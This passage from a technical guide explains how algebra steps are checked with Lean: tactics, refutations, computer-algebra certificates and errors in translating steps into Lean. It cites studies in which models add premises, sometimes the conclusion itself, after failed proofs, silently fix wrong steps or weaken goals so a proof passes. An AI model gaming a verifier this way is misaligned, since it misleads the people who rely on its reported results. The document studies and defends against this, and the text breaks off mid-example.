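`field_simp` clears the denominator, which leaves an equation such as x² − 1 = (x + 1)(x − 1) for `ring` to prove. It must first prove that the denominator is not zero. According to the Lean community's tactic index, it tries `positivity` and `norm_num`, among other things, and skips any cancellation whose condition it cannot prove. The tactic `field` is shorthand for `field_simp` followed by `ring`.

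The hypothesis is necessary because Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so at x = 1 the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* calls this a "junk value" convention. The convention sometimes lets a proof succeed without a condition that the written step needs. For example, the tactic index includes a proof that a/(ab) − 1/b = 0 assuming only that a ≠ 0, since both terms are 0 in Lean when b = 0.

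#### Consequences of equations

`linarith` found its own proof that x = 3. With `linear_combination` we supply the reason ourselves:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 2*x + 3*y = 12) (h₂ : x - y = 1) : x = 3 := by
  linear_combination (h₁ + 3*h₂)/5
```

Adding three times the second equation to the first gives 5x = 15, and dividing by 5 gives x = 3. The `linear_combination` tactic checks this by performing the stated operations on the hypotheses, subtracting the resulting equation from the goal, and running `ring` to prove that the difference is zero (Macbeth, 2024, *Narrowing the scope of `linear_combination`*). The coefficients may contain variables. For example, if h is the equation a = b, then `linear_combination (a + b)*h` proves a² = b².

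#### Inequalities

`linarith` assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. Take an example from its documentation, the three inequalities

```
2x − 3y < 0
−4x + 2z < 0
12y − 4z < 0
```

The inequalities 2x < 3y, −4x + 2z < 0 and 12y − 4z < 0 cannot all hold, because multiplying them by 4, 2 and 1 and adding gives 0 < 0. Mathlib's `linarith` tactic finds these multipliers with what its documentation calls an "untrusted oracle", by default the simplex algorithm from linear programming. `ring` then checks that the terms cancel. For linear inequalities over the real or rational numbers, this method finds a contradiction whenever there is one.

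Products of variables need `nlinarith`:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : x > 2) : x^2 > 4 := by
  nlinarith
```

Before running `linarith`, `nlinarith` adds the fact that every square appearing in the problem is nonnegative, along with the products of pairs of hypotheses, including the negated goal. To prove x² > 4 from x > 2, it multiplies x − 2 > 0 by itself to get x² − 4x + 4 > 0. `linarith` then adds this to the negated goal, 4 − x² ≥ 0, and four times x − 2 > 0. The left side cancels, leaving the contradiction 0 > 0.

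#### Numbers

`norm_num` evaluates expressions made of explicit numbers. It can prove that 7/15 rounds to 0.4667, the claim that an earlier checker rejected because it had stated it as an exact equation:

```
example : (0.46665 : ℝ) ≤ 7/15 ∧ (7/15 : ℝ) < 0.46675 := by
  norm_num
```

#### The algebra solver in `grind`

`grind` is a general tactic that combines several solvers, one of which handles polynomial equations. This solver turns each equation into a rewriting rule, such as xy ↦ −x + 2 for xy + x − 2 = 0, and derives new rules where existing ones overlap. For instance, it can prove xy = 1 from x²y = 1 and xy² = y. Both x²y and xy² divide x²y², which the first equation reduces to y and the second reduces to xy, so xy = y. Multiplying by x gives x²y = xy, and since x²y = 1, xy = 1.

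For fractions, the solver replaces a/b with a·b⁻¹ and treats a zero denominator as a separate case when necessary. It can also verify plain identities quickly. Shen (2026) reports in conference slides that it verified (x + 1)²⁰ = (x² + 2x + 1)¹⁰ over the integers in 261 milliseconds.

### Why a failed tactic proves nothing

Consider the claim 2xy ≤ x² + y². It is true for all real x and y because the right side minus the left side is (x − y)². `linarith` fails because it treats x², y² and xy as unrelated unknowns. `nlinarith` adds x² ≥ 0, y² ≥ 0 and the products of all pairs of facts, including the negated goal, but no combination of these gives a contradiction. The square it needs, (x − y)², doesn't appear in the problem. If we supply it, the proof goes through:

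```
example (x y : ℝ) : 2*x*y ≤ x^2 + y^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

Every tactic in this section fails on some true claims:

| Tactic | True claim it fails to prove | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| `ring` | If a = b, then a² = b² | `linear_combination`, because `ring` ignores hypotheses |
| `field` | a/(a + b) + b/(b + a) = 1, given b + a ≠ 0 | `ring_nf at *`, then `field` |
| `norm_num` | (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 | `ring` |
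| `linarith` | No integer x satisfies 2x = 1 | `omega`, which handles integers |
| `nlinarith` | 2xy ≤ x² + y² | The same tactic with the square (x − y)² |
| `positivity` | x² − 2x + 2 > 0 | `nlinarith`, because `positivity` cannot handle the subtraction |
| `linear_combination` with any coefficient | If a² = 0, then a = 0 | The option `exp := 2`, which squares the goal first |
| `grind` limited to 100 algebra steps | A five-variable example in its documentation | A higher limit |

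In the `field` example, the only obstacle is that the two equal denominators are written in different orders, and putting them in the same order first removes it. `ring` has a similar weakness with functions it doesn't recognise. According to the Mathlib documentation, it treats sin(x + y) and sin(y + x) as separate unknowns, or "atoms", unless its variant `ring_nf` first rewrites their arguments.

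Failures of this kind are common in model-written Lean code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model to audit 30 steps that failed because a tactic could not close the goal, and it classified 23 of them as mathematically sound. Of 30 steps that failed because a rewriting rule ran in the wrong direction, it classified 28 as sound. The exact figures are uncertain because the classifications came from a model, but a checker that treated every failure as an error would reject a lot of correct work.

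The tactic `decide` evaluates a claim by running a decision procedure, and its error messages distinguish a false claim from one it could not evaluate. The Lean community's *Automation* gives the example of 1 ≠ 1, for which the error is that `decide` proved the claim false. When `decide` cannot evaluate a claim, the error shows where the evaluation got stuck. But `decide` doesn't accept claims with free variables, and it doesn't help with general statements about real numbers.

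### Proving that a step is wrong

To refute a step in Lean, we prove its negation. An identity makes a claim about every allowed value, so a single counterexample is enough. For the faulty result in the opening derivation, x = 1 works:

```
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 = 4*x + 10 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1
  norm_num at h1
```

`∀ x : ℝ` means "for every real x", and `¬` means "not". The proof assumes that the identity holds for every x, applies it to x = 1, and uses `norm_num` to reduce the result to 16 = 14, a contradiction.

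The position of the ¬ is important. It would be easy to keep x as a variable and negate only the equation:

```
example (x : ℝ) : (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 ≠ 4*x + 10
```

The statement that the two sides differ for every x is false, because they agree at x = 1/2. The original claim is also false, so a checker that tried to prove only these two statements would fail both times and report a wrong step as undecided.

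If the step has hypotheses, the counterexample must satisfy them. The step from x² = 9 to x = 3 is wrong because −3 satisfies the first equation but not the second:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x^2 = 9 ∧ x ≠ 3 :=
  ⟨-3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

`∃` means "there exists", and the last line gives the value followed by proofs of the two conditions. Side conditions belong in the same list. A counterexample to √(t²) = t, where t is a length, must have t positive, so t = −1 doesn't count. If some quantities are defined in terms of others, as in the faulty Lagrange identity, the negation should range only over the independent ones.

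Requiring actual values also protects against contradictory hypotheses. Lean can prove any goal and its negation from x = 2 and x = 3. But it cannot prove that some x satisfies both hypotheses and violates the goal, because no x equals both 2 and 3.

A checker can try to prove both the step and its correctly quantified negation. The step is confirmed if the first proof succeeds, refuted if the second does, and undecided if both attempts fail. HERMES runs the two attempts in parallel and returns a proof, a counter-proof or a failure. In the published experiments, it samples up to four proofs and stops Lean after 60 seconds, so some failures may only mean that the search was too short.

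A Python script can search for a counterexample outside Lean by trying thousands of values. If it finds one, Lean only has to evaluate both sides at that point.

### Finding a proof with computer algebra

The work of proving a step can also be divided between finding an answer and checking it. *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems* (Harrison, 1994), a set of slides, describes a connection that Harrison and Laurent Théry built between the proof assistant HOL and the computer algebra system Maple. HOL could send Maple a question, and the slides list three ways to treat the answer: trust it completely, trust it partially and mark the resulting theorem, or check it. *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple* (Harrison and Théry, 1998) takes the third approach. Its method separates finding a solution from verifying it, which works well for problems such as factoring and integration.

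Harrison's example is the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple returns

```
−⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔
```

HOL can differentiate this, but neither system simplified the derivative to sin³t. So they replaced sin t with x and cos t with y, subtracted x³, and asked Maple to factor the difference:

```
−⅓(2xy² − x³) + ⅔x − x³ = −⅔x(x² + y² − 1)
```

HOL verified the factorization by multiplying out. The last factor is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1, so Maple's integral was right. In Lean, the same argument takes one line, with Maple's other factor as the coefficient of the trigonometric identity:

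```
example (t : ℝ) :
    -(1/3)*(2*Real.sin t*Real.cos t*Real.cos t - Real.sin t^3)
      + (2/3)*Real.sin t = Real.sin t^3 := by
  linear_combination -(2/3)*Real.sin t*Real.sin_sq_add_cos_sq t
```

#### A certificate worked by hand

Information that makes a claim easy to check is called a certificate. For a claim that one polynomial equation follows from others, the coefficients in `linear_combination` are a certificate. An exercise in *Basics of polyrith*, a tutorial, asks for a proof that (x + y)² = 20 if x − y = 4 and xy = 1. We need polynomials A and B such that

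```
(x + y)² − 20 = A·(x − y − 4) + B·(xy − 1)
```

Dividing the left side by x − y − 4 gives

```
(x + y)² − 20 = (x + 3y + 4)(x − y − 4) + 4y² + 16y − 4
```

The division then gets stuck, because the remainder contains no x, while the leading terms of both premises, x and xy, do. This doesn't mean that the claim is false. We can combine the premises to eliminate x:

```
(xy − 1) − y(x − y − 4) = y² + 4y − 1
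```

The remainder is exactly four times this polynomial. Substituting it gives A = x + 3y + 4 − 4y = x − y + 4 and B = 4, and Lean accepts them:

```
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x - y = 4) (h₂ : x*y = 1) : (x + y)^2 = 20 := by
  linear_combination (x - y + 4)*h₁ + 4*h₂
```

Computer algebra systems automate this. Buchberger's algorithm adds combinations like y² + 4y − 1 to the premises until dividing any combination of them by the enlarged set leaves a remainder of zero. The resulting set is a Gröbner basis, which here consists of x − y − 4 and y² + 4y − 1.

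Lean's check doesn't depend on how A and B were found. If the computer algebra system had returned B = 3, then xy − 1 would be left over and `ring` would fail. A bug in the search can therefore leave us without a proof, but it can't make Lean accept a false one.

The method also helps refute wrong steps. If the derivation had claimed (x + y)² = 18, division by the Gröbner basis would leave a remainder of 2. So (x + y)² − 18 equals 2 at every point that satisfies the premises, and the claim fails there. To complete the refutation, we need one real point that satisfies the premises, such as x = 2 + √5 and y = −2 + √5.

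#### Polyrith and what replaced it

The documentation page *polyrith Tactic* describes `linear_combination` as a "certificate checker" that leaves the user to find good coefficients. The tactic `polyrith` found the coefficients automatically by sending the hypotheses and the goal over the internet to Sage, an open-source computer algebra system. It then turned the coefficients it received into a call to `linear_combination`. Dhruv Bhatia, then an undergraduate at Brown University, contributed `polyrith` to Mathlib in July 2022.

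The server that `polyrith` used has since shut down, and Mathlib no longer supports the tactic. In a discussion between Buzzard, Best and Irving (2025), Kevin Buzzard suggested that language models might have overwhelmed the server with requests. He also pointed out that every successful call had suggested a `linear_combination` line that still works without the server.

Mathlib's documentation recommends `grobner` in the meantime. This tactic uses the algebra solver in `grind`, so it needs no outside software. Morrison (2025) reused the old `polyrith` tests for it. `grobner` can prove the goal but doesn't print coefficients that a person could read or save.

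Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*, restore the connection to outside software. Their tactics send the problem to Sage or SymPy, which can run on the user's own computer, and check the returned coefficients in Lean. They support only polynomials with rational coefficients and one way of ordering terms. One of their examples shows that 1 is a combination of x and 1 − xy:

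```
1 = y·x + 1·(1 − xy)
```

If a derivation's premises include x = 0 and xy = 1, this certificate proves that the two contradict each other. A step checker could run the same test on every list of premises before using it.

Their tactic `gb_solve` can also prove that no certificate of this form exists, but this doesn't refute the step. In another of their examples, it proves that x + y is not a combination of x + y² and y². Yet if x + y² = 0 and y² = 0, then y and x are both 0, and so is x + y. The missing certificate exists for the square instead:

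```
(x + y)² = (x + 2y)·((x + y²) − y²) + y²
```

If asked, `gb_solve` can search for a power of the polynomial that is a combination of the premises. This search still misses some steps that are valid over the real numbers. For example, if x and y are real and x² + y² = 0, then x = 0, but no power of x is a multiple of x² + y². The step is false over the complex numbers, where x = 1 and y = i satisfy the premise, so a proof has to use the fact that real squares are never negative.

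### What a compiled proof guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof, the goal follows from the hypotheses for all values of the declared types, given Lean's axioms. This holds whether the proof came from a person, a language model, a tactic or Sage. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the written step. A file can also get through Lean without a full proof in three ways.

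Lean allows `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. This is useful while writing a proof, and HERMES uses it to test whether a translated statement is valid Lean before looking for a proof. But Lean only prints the warning "declaration uses `sorry`", so a script that looks only for errors would accept any step whose proof is `sorry`, including a false one.

Code can also declare new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof:

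```
axiom shortcut (x : ℝ) : (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 = 4*x + 10

theorem step1 (x : ℝ) : (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 = 4*x + 10 :=
  shortcut x
```

This compiles without a warning, although the identity is false. The kernel has correctly checked that the theorem follows from the axiom. Since the axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic, Lean can prove any statement from it.

The third way is `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`. It compiles a decision procedure to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result through an axiom. This can be much faster than calculating in the kernel, but the proof also depends on Lean's compiler and on any substitute code the compiler uses for a definition. People usually use it when a calculation is too large for other methods. In an exchange between Morrison and Wang (2026), Kim Morrison tried `grobner` on a hard polynomial problem with a limit of a million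 steps, and Lean crashed after using more than 128 gigabytes of memory. Weiyi Wang, who was formalizing an old problem for fun, settled for `native_decide`. That is reasonable for a hobby project, but a checker should report such a result separately from an ordinary proof.

All three leave a trace that the command `#print axioms` shows. For an ordinary theorem about real numbers, the output looks like this:

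```
theorem step2 (x : ℝ) : (x + 3)^2 - (x - 1)^2 = 8*x + 8 := by ring

#print axioms step2
-- 'step2' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These three are Lean's standard axioms, and most of Mathlib relies on them. For a proof that uses `sorry`, the command would also list `sorryAx`, and for the faulty theorem above it would list `shortcut`. A step checker is safest accepting only the three standard axioms. The command needs a named theorem, so the checker has to write `theorem step2` instead of `example`.

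A model that writes the whole file can also change the theorem, for instance by adding a hypothesis that makes it easier to prove. The list of axioms wouldn't reveal this, because the altered theorem may have a valid proof. The checker should settle the statement first, ask the model only for the proof, and confirm that the statement is unchanged after Lean has compiled the file.

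## Where translation into Lean changes the step

Settling the statement before looking for a proof only helps if the statement matches the written step. At minimum, a correct step should become a true statement and a wrong step a false one. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) name the two ways this can fail. Silent correction turns a wrong step into a true statement, which causes a false acceptance. Error induction turns a correct step into a false statement, which causes a false rejection.

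To measure both, they took 12,784 steps from solutions that experts had judged error-free and had GPT-5.2 put a plausible mistake into a copy of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. A prover model then tried to prove each statement and its negation. Many examples in this section are translations of these altered steps, with shortened names.

### Wrong steps that become provable

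Translation can make a false claim provable, most simply by correcting it. One altered step contained the equation 2 × 54 = 118, but the translation model StepFun-Formalizer wrote a theorem with 108 instead, which Lean proved.

A translation can also keep the wrong claim and add contradictory hypotheses, from which any goal follows. One correct step started from 3ˣ = 5, with x real, and concluded that 3ˣ⁺² = 45. The altered version had 51, and Kimina, another translation model, produced this:

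```
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x + 2) = 51
```

The statement is vacuously true because no natural number x satisfies h, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. Kimina had declared x real when it translated the correct version. For another false claim, 1000 − 2 = 686, it invented premises about two rates that together imply 15,000 = 10,290.

Sometimes the conclusion itself appears among the hypotheses. One step said that change is the amount paid minus the total cost, and the altered version had a plus sign. Claude Opus 4.7 translated it as

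```
example (change paid cost : ℝ) (h : change = paid + cost) :
    change = paid + cost := h
```

The original step is closer to a definition than to a claim, so a checker should have set it aside before translation.

A weakened goal keeps so little of the step that it can hardly fail. In one solution, the length of a line segment was 13 units, and the altered version said 12. GPT-5.2 dropped the endpoints and the distance formula:

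```
example : (12 : ℝ) = 12 := rfl
```

A subtler case involved three equations for a = log₂x, b = log₂y and c = log₂z, with a wrong number on the right of the third. Qwen Plus translated the step as a claim that some real a, b and c satisfy all three equations. These equations have a solution whatever numbers are on the right, so the translated claim was true despite the error.

Finally, the translator can add an assumption that the text never made. The wrong step from x² = 9 to x = 3 passes if x cannot be negative:

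```
example (x : ℝ) (h : x^2 = 9) (hx : 0 ≤ x) : x = 3 := by
  nlinarith
```

If x is a length, the hypothesis `hx` is justified and the verdict is correct. But if the text allows x = −3, the checker has confirmed a step that loses a solution.

### Correct steps that become false

Leaving out an assumption has the opposite effect. One solution used the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1 and correctly stated that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. The translation model Herald kept only one fact about the roots, that their product is 1:

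```
example (a b c : ℂ) (h : a*b*c = 1) : a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 3
```

The prover refuted this with a = 1 and b = c = −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

Definitions from earlier lines can disappear in the same way. If a derivation sets u = x + 1 and later writes u² = x² + 2x + 1, the second line is correct. A translator that sees only that line may declare u as a new variable:

```
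example (x u : ℝ) : u^2 = x^2 + 2*x + 1
```

This is false at x = u = 0. Adding the hypothesis `(hu : u = x + 1)` restores the meaning.

Sometimes the writer left the assumption out too. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. The empty set is both, but it has no point at which a function could attain a maximum, so the literal translation is false. Mathematicians implicitly assume that the set is not empty. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems stated in Lean, treats missing such a convention as a different kind of error from omitting a hypothesis that the source states.

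A translator therefore can't avoid trouble just by refusing to add hypotheses. Some hypotheses will have to come from a convention rather than from the derivation, and the translator should say which convention.

### Undefined values, number types and notation

Some errors can change the verdict in either direction. Many of them come from conventions like the one for division by zero, which Lean needs because a function must return a value for every input of its type:

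| Expression | On paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| x/0, for real x | Undefined | 0 |
| √(−4), as a real number | Undefined | 0 |
| ln 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| ln(−3), as a real number | Undefined | ln 3 |
| 3 − 5, with natural numbers | −2 | 0 |
| 7/2, with natural numbers or integers | 3.5 | 3 |

Because 0/0 is 0 in Lean, the following needs no condition on x:

```
example (x : ℝ) : x^2/x = x := by
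  rw [pow_two, mul_self_div_self]
```

Lean defines division by zero as 0, so a step that omits the condition x ≠ 0 may be either accepted or rejected. For real x, x²/x = x can be proved in Lean without the condition, although on paper the left side is undefined at x = 0. The step x/x = 1 is false in Lean without the condition, because the left side equals 0 at x = 0.

Logarithms behave similarly. The rule ln(x²) = 2 ln x fails on paper for negative x, but Lean proves it for every real x:

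```
example (x : ℝ) : Real.log (x^2) = 2*Real.log x := by
  exact_mod_cast Real.log_pow 2 x
```

A checker can catch undefined expressions by listing every division, square root and logarithm in the written step and having Lean prove separately that each is defined. For x²/x = x, Lean must also prove x ≠ 0, which is possible only if the derivation rules out x = 0.

#### Natural numbers by default

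Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers unless something in the statement indicates another type. Two correct pieces of arithmetic then become false:

```
example : ¬ (3 - 5 + 5 = 3) := by norm_num
example : ¬ (7/2*2 = 7) := by norm_num
```

Lean treats numerals as natural numbers by default, so subtraction stops at 0 and division rounds down. As a result, `3 - 5 + 5 = 3` and `7 / 2 * 2 = 7` are true over the reals but false in Lean as written. The first left side is 0 + 5 = 5 and the second is 3 × 2 = 6. Writing `(3 : ℝ)` and `(7 : ℝ)` on the left sides makes Lean use real arithmetic, and both equations then hold.

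The same rounding can hide a mistake. An altered step factored n² + 5n + 4 as (n + 2)(n + 3), which is n² + 5n + 6. Both expressions were denominators, and Qwen Plus made n a natural number:

```
example : ∀ n : ℕ, 1/(n^2 + 5*n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)*(n + 3))
```

Both denominators are always greater than 1, so Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 and the false factorisation becomes a theorem.

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort translation errors into 28 types, including truncation errors like these. They point out that Lean's tactics for converting between number types can help with a proof but can't repair a wrong statement.

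#### Brackets and digits

Another of their types covers operator precedence. In Lean, a function applies only to the term right after it, so `Real.log 2*x` means (ln 2)·x. If a translator forgets the brackets in ln(2x) = ln 2 + ln x, it gets

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : Real.log 2*x = Real.log 2 + Real.log x
```

The two sides of the Lean statement agree at x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 4 they are 4 ln 2 and 3 ln 2. The statement is therefore false, even though the written step is correct.

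In a published example from Safe, the step checker built by Liu and colleagues, the Lean translation misreads a number. The problem concerns 21420N, where N is the last digit, so the number is 214200 + N, but the Lean statement has 21420 + N. The error did no harm because the step was about divisibility by 3, and both 21420 and 214200 are multiples of 3. If the step had been about divisibility by 8, the check would reject the correct claim that 214208 is divisible by 8, because 21420 + 8 is not. It would also accept the wrong claim that 214204 is divisible by 8, because 21420 + 4 is.

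### How often models repair or pad a statement

Cornish and colleagues found high rates of silent correction in all four models trained specifically for translation. Goedel-Formalizer performed best of the four on correct steps, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four problem sets. The likely cause is training that rewards provable statements, which teaches a model to correct errors in its input.

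When a simple program rather than GPT-5.2 altered the steps, the share of Goedel's translations that the prover could prove rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. Mechanical changes to a number or sign may be easier for a model to detect and undo. The measured rates are probably too low, since they count only statements that the prover proved within two attempts.

Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected far fewer steps. Their prompt told them to formalize mistakes exactly as written, which may partly explain the difference. Including that instruction seems a simple precaution, though the examples from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus show that it doesn't always work.

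Models that translate whole proofs also change what they translate. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to problems and their proofs. An edit might change "2x = 14" to "2x = 16" after the line 2x + 3 = 17, or delete the justification for a claim. The seven models they tested often restored the original content instead of translating the edit. Four of the seven were theorem provers, which are normally used to find working proofs rather than to translate existing ones.

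#### Adding assumptions when a proof fails

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models change the premises to make a proof succeed. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and the proof in one pass. Both models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

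The result was different when the model did the two jobs separately. It first translated the premises and the goal, then received its own translation with instructions to change nothing and supply the proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the new premise was the conclusion itself, and in 12 it contradicted the other premises. Runs with added premises took more attempts on average, so GPT-5 probably added them after its first proofs failed.

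Checking afterwards that the premises are unchanged catches any added premises, but not mistakes in the translation itself. DeepSeek-R1 made such a mistake with an argument whose premise said that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and whose conclusion said that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both as the same statement, which hid the fact that the argument needed another premise, that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo.

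These were logic puzzles in which the model had to invent every predicate. Algebra gives a translator less freedom because Mathlib fixes the meaning of addition and equality, but the translator can still choose the hypotheses. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its translating model not to add hypotheses and to leave a hard proof unfinished: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem."

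### Measuring translation accuracy

Most measurements use whole problems, which are usually longer than single steps. Wu, Huang and colleagues report in *StepFun-Formalizer* that their largest model correctly translated 40.5% of the problems in FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% of those in ProverBench on the first attempt. They counted a translation as correct if it was equivalent to a statement written by a person according to a test called BEq, which checks whether Lean can derive each statement from the other using a restricted set of tactics. They allowed only `exact?`, which searches the library for a result that closes the goal.

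A test this strict rejects many good translations. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a related test, BEq+, which allows somewhat more automation. Its matches are correct 98.0% of the time, but it finds only 48.3% of equivalent pairs. Comparing statements by unfolding definitions alone produces no false matches and finds 30.9% of equivalent pairs. That method can't even match m + 0 with 0 + m, because Lean's definition of addition simplifies only the first.

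Allowing stronger tactics can make an equivalence check accept statements that mean different things. For example, n·1 = n and n + 0 = n are different statements, but Lean can prove both, so it can also prove that each implies the other. With unlimited automation, the check would count 1 + 1 = 2 as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. This problem is especially likely with algebra steps, because tactics such as `ring` can prove most correct identities without using the other statement.

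The human-written statements aren't reliable either. Min and colleagues cite corrections to 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet, a widely used test set, and at least 58 of 672 in PutnamBench. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes a reference statement in which one side of an "if and only if" is always true. A model that translates such a problem correctly gets no credit.

Experts who read a sample of translations judged 50.0% of StepFun-Formalizer's correct, compared with 35.7% of Kimina's. The most common error in both was misunderstanding the problem. In one example, donuts cost $7.49 a dozen, but Kimina's statement set the price at $7.49 per donut. The statement also failed to compile, for an unrelated reason. If it had compiled, the correct answer of $344.54 for 46 dozen would have been false under that price.

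Results vary a lot with the subject. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. Min and colleagues report that a larger Goedel-Formalizer scored 0.0% on a set of geometry problems that use definitions from outside Mathlib, while the general model it was trained from scored 20.6%. For single steps, a model judged that about 81% of Safe's compiled statements matched the text.

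### Ways to catch a mistranslation

#### Compiling

Compiling catches references to functions that don't exist and expressions whose types don't match. It doesn't catch any of the mistranslations shown in code in this section, because they are all valid Lean.

A compile error is also ambiguous when the translation includes the proof, because the mistake may be in the original step or in the translation. The tutoring system in *LeanTutor*, by Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, translates a student's proof into Lean tactics one step at a time. If Lean reports only that there is more to prove, the system treats the step as correct. It treats any other error as the student's mistake. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the system accurately translated 32.9% of the steps in correct proofs, or 56.8% when it also had a reference solution, so many of the errors it reported to students could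 have come from its own translations.

#### Translating back

A second model can translate the Lean statement back into English, and a person or a program then compares the result with the original. This exposes weakened goals, such as 12 = 12, and hypotheses that were not in the original. But Wang and colleagues warn that the back-translation can hide errors. For Kimina's vacuous theorem, a natural back-translation would be "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", which matches the altered step exactly but omits the type that made the theorem vacuous. Truncated division can't be seen either, because 7/2 is written the same way in Lean and in English. Printing the type of every variable beside the formula would help.

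#### A model as judge

A judge model reads the step and the Lean statement together and decides whether they match. Wang and colleagues trained one, FormalRx-8B, that also classifies any error, locates it and proposes a correction. Its F1 score was 0.88 for deciding whether a statement matches and 0.71 for classifying the error. Another model planted the errors in FormalRx-8B's training and test data, so it may do worse on errors that arise naturally.

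Model judges tend to miss plausible substitutions. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and its reasoning shows the substitution. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, did not flag the change.

#### Trying to prove False

To test for contradictory hypotheses, we keep them and replace the goal with `False`:

```
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : False
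```

If Lean proves `False` from the theorem's hypotheses, the theorem is vacuous. If it doesn't, the theorem may still be vacuous, unless we find values that satisfy all the hypotheses. This test can't detect an assumed conclusion, a weakened goal or an unsupported assumption, because the hypotheses in those cases can all be true together.

A correct translation can contain contradictory premises. A proof that √2 is irrational begins by assuming that √2 is rational, and its last step has contradictory premises on purpose. A checker should therefore flag the contradiction and check how the text uses it.

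#### Searching for counterexamples

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that automatic searches for counterexamples have worked well for finding wrong specifications in proof assistants. When a problem's original statement is known to be true, a counterexample to the Lean version means that the translation is wrong. In a derivation, the written step itself may be false, so someone has to check whether the counterexample also satisfies the conditions in the text. The search can't expose a false acceptance, because the Lean statement is then true and has no counterexample.

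#### Comparing several translations

To prepare training data, Wu and colleagues had Kimina translate each problem 16 times. They discarded statements that did not compile, grouped the rest by BEq, and chose one from the largest group. This removes occasional errors but not those that most of the translations share. If a model usually corrects 118 to 108, the largest group will have 108, and the one faithful translation will not be chosen.

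When a step has several Lean translations, whether they disagree is more informative for checking than which one is selected. If Lean proves one translation and refutes another, at least one of them misstates the step, and the checker should report the step as undecided until someone has compared both translations with the text.

#### Measuring what the translation kept and added

In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues evaluate a later version of LeanTutor with two measures. Information preservation is the share of the student's statements that have a match in the Lean version, so it falls when the translation drops an assumption. Non-dilution is the share of Lean statements that have a match in the student's text, so it falls when the translation adds an assumption the student didn't make.

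They tested 100 student proofs from a university linear algebra course, comparing the text with Lean at three levels of detail:

| What counts as a Lean statement | Information preservation | Non-dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems and lemmas | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| Claims stated inside proofs | 0.763 | 0.405 |
| The state of the proof after each tactic | 0.410 | 0.104 |

At the level of lemmas, about 28% of what students wrote had no match in the Lean version, and about 21% of the Lean lemmas contained something the student had not written. The low non-dilution in the other two rows is less worrying, because a Lean proof needs many small steps that people leave out. A model translates each Lean statement into English before matching it, so the measures can miss the same changes of number type that back-translation misses.

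#### Altering the step on purpose

A checker can also apply the method behind FaithformBench to a single step. It changes a number to make the step false, has the same model translate the altered step, and runs Lean again. If Lean still finds a proof, the model has probably corrected the error, made the claim trivial, or added contradictory assumptions, and the proof of the original step deserves little trust.

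Changing a step's conclusion to a false one and checking that Lean refutes it does not detect unsupported assumptions added by the translator. Suppose the translator adds x ≥ 0 to the step from x² = 9 to x = 3. When the conclusion is changed to x = 4, Lean refutes the statement and the translator passes the test, even though the added assumption hides the lost solution x = −3.

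## What Lean-based step checkers achieve and how to read a failed proof

A checker built on Lean must handle translations that are sometimes wrong and provers that sometimes fail on true statements. Three published systems use the resulting verdicts differently. Safe checks every step of a finished solution and uses the pattern of results to choose among solutions. HERMES checks selected claims while a model is still solving the problem. LeanPRM uses Lean only to label training examples for a model that reads ordinary prose once trained.

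### Checking every step of a finished solution

In Safe, by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o either translates a step into a Lean statement or decides that it needs no check. Its instructions are to translate every calculation, however simple. If the statement compiles, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gets up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

- no check needed
- translation failed
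- translated and proved
- translated but not proved

Safe never tries to prove a step's negation, so a false step ends in the same state as a true step that it fails to prove.

One of the problems asks which real x make 1/(|x² + 3x − 4| + |x² + 9x + 20|) undefined. A step in the solution says that the denominator is zero exactly when x + 4 = 0. The translation is

```
example (x : ℝ) :
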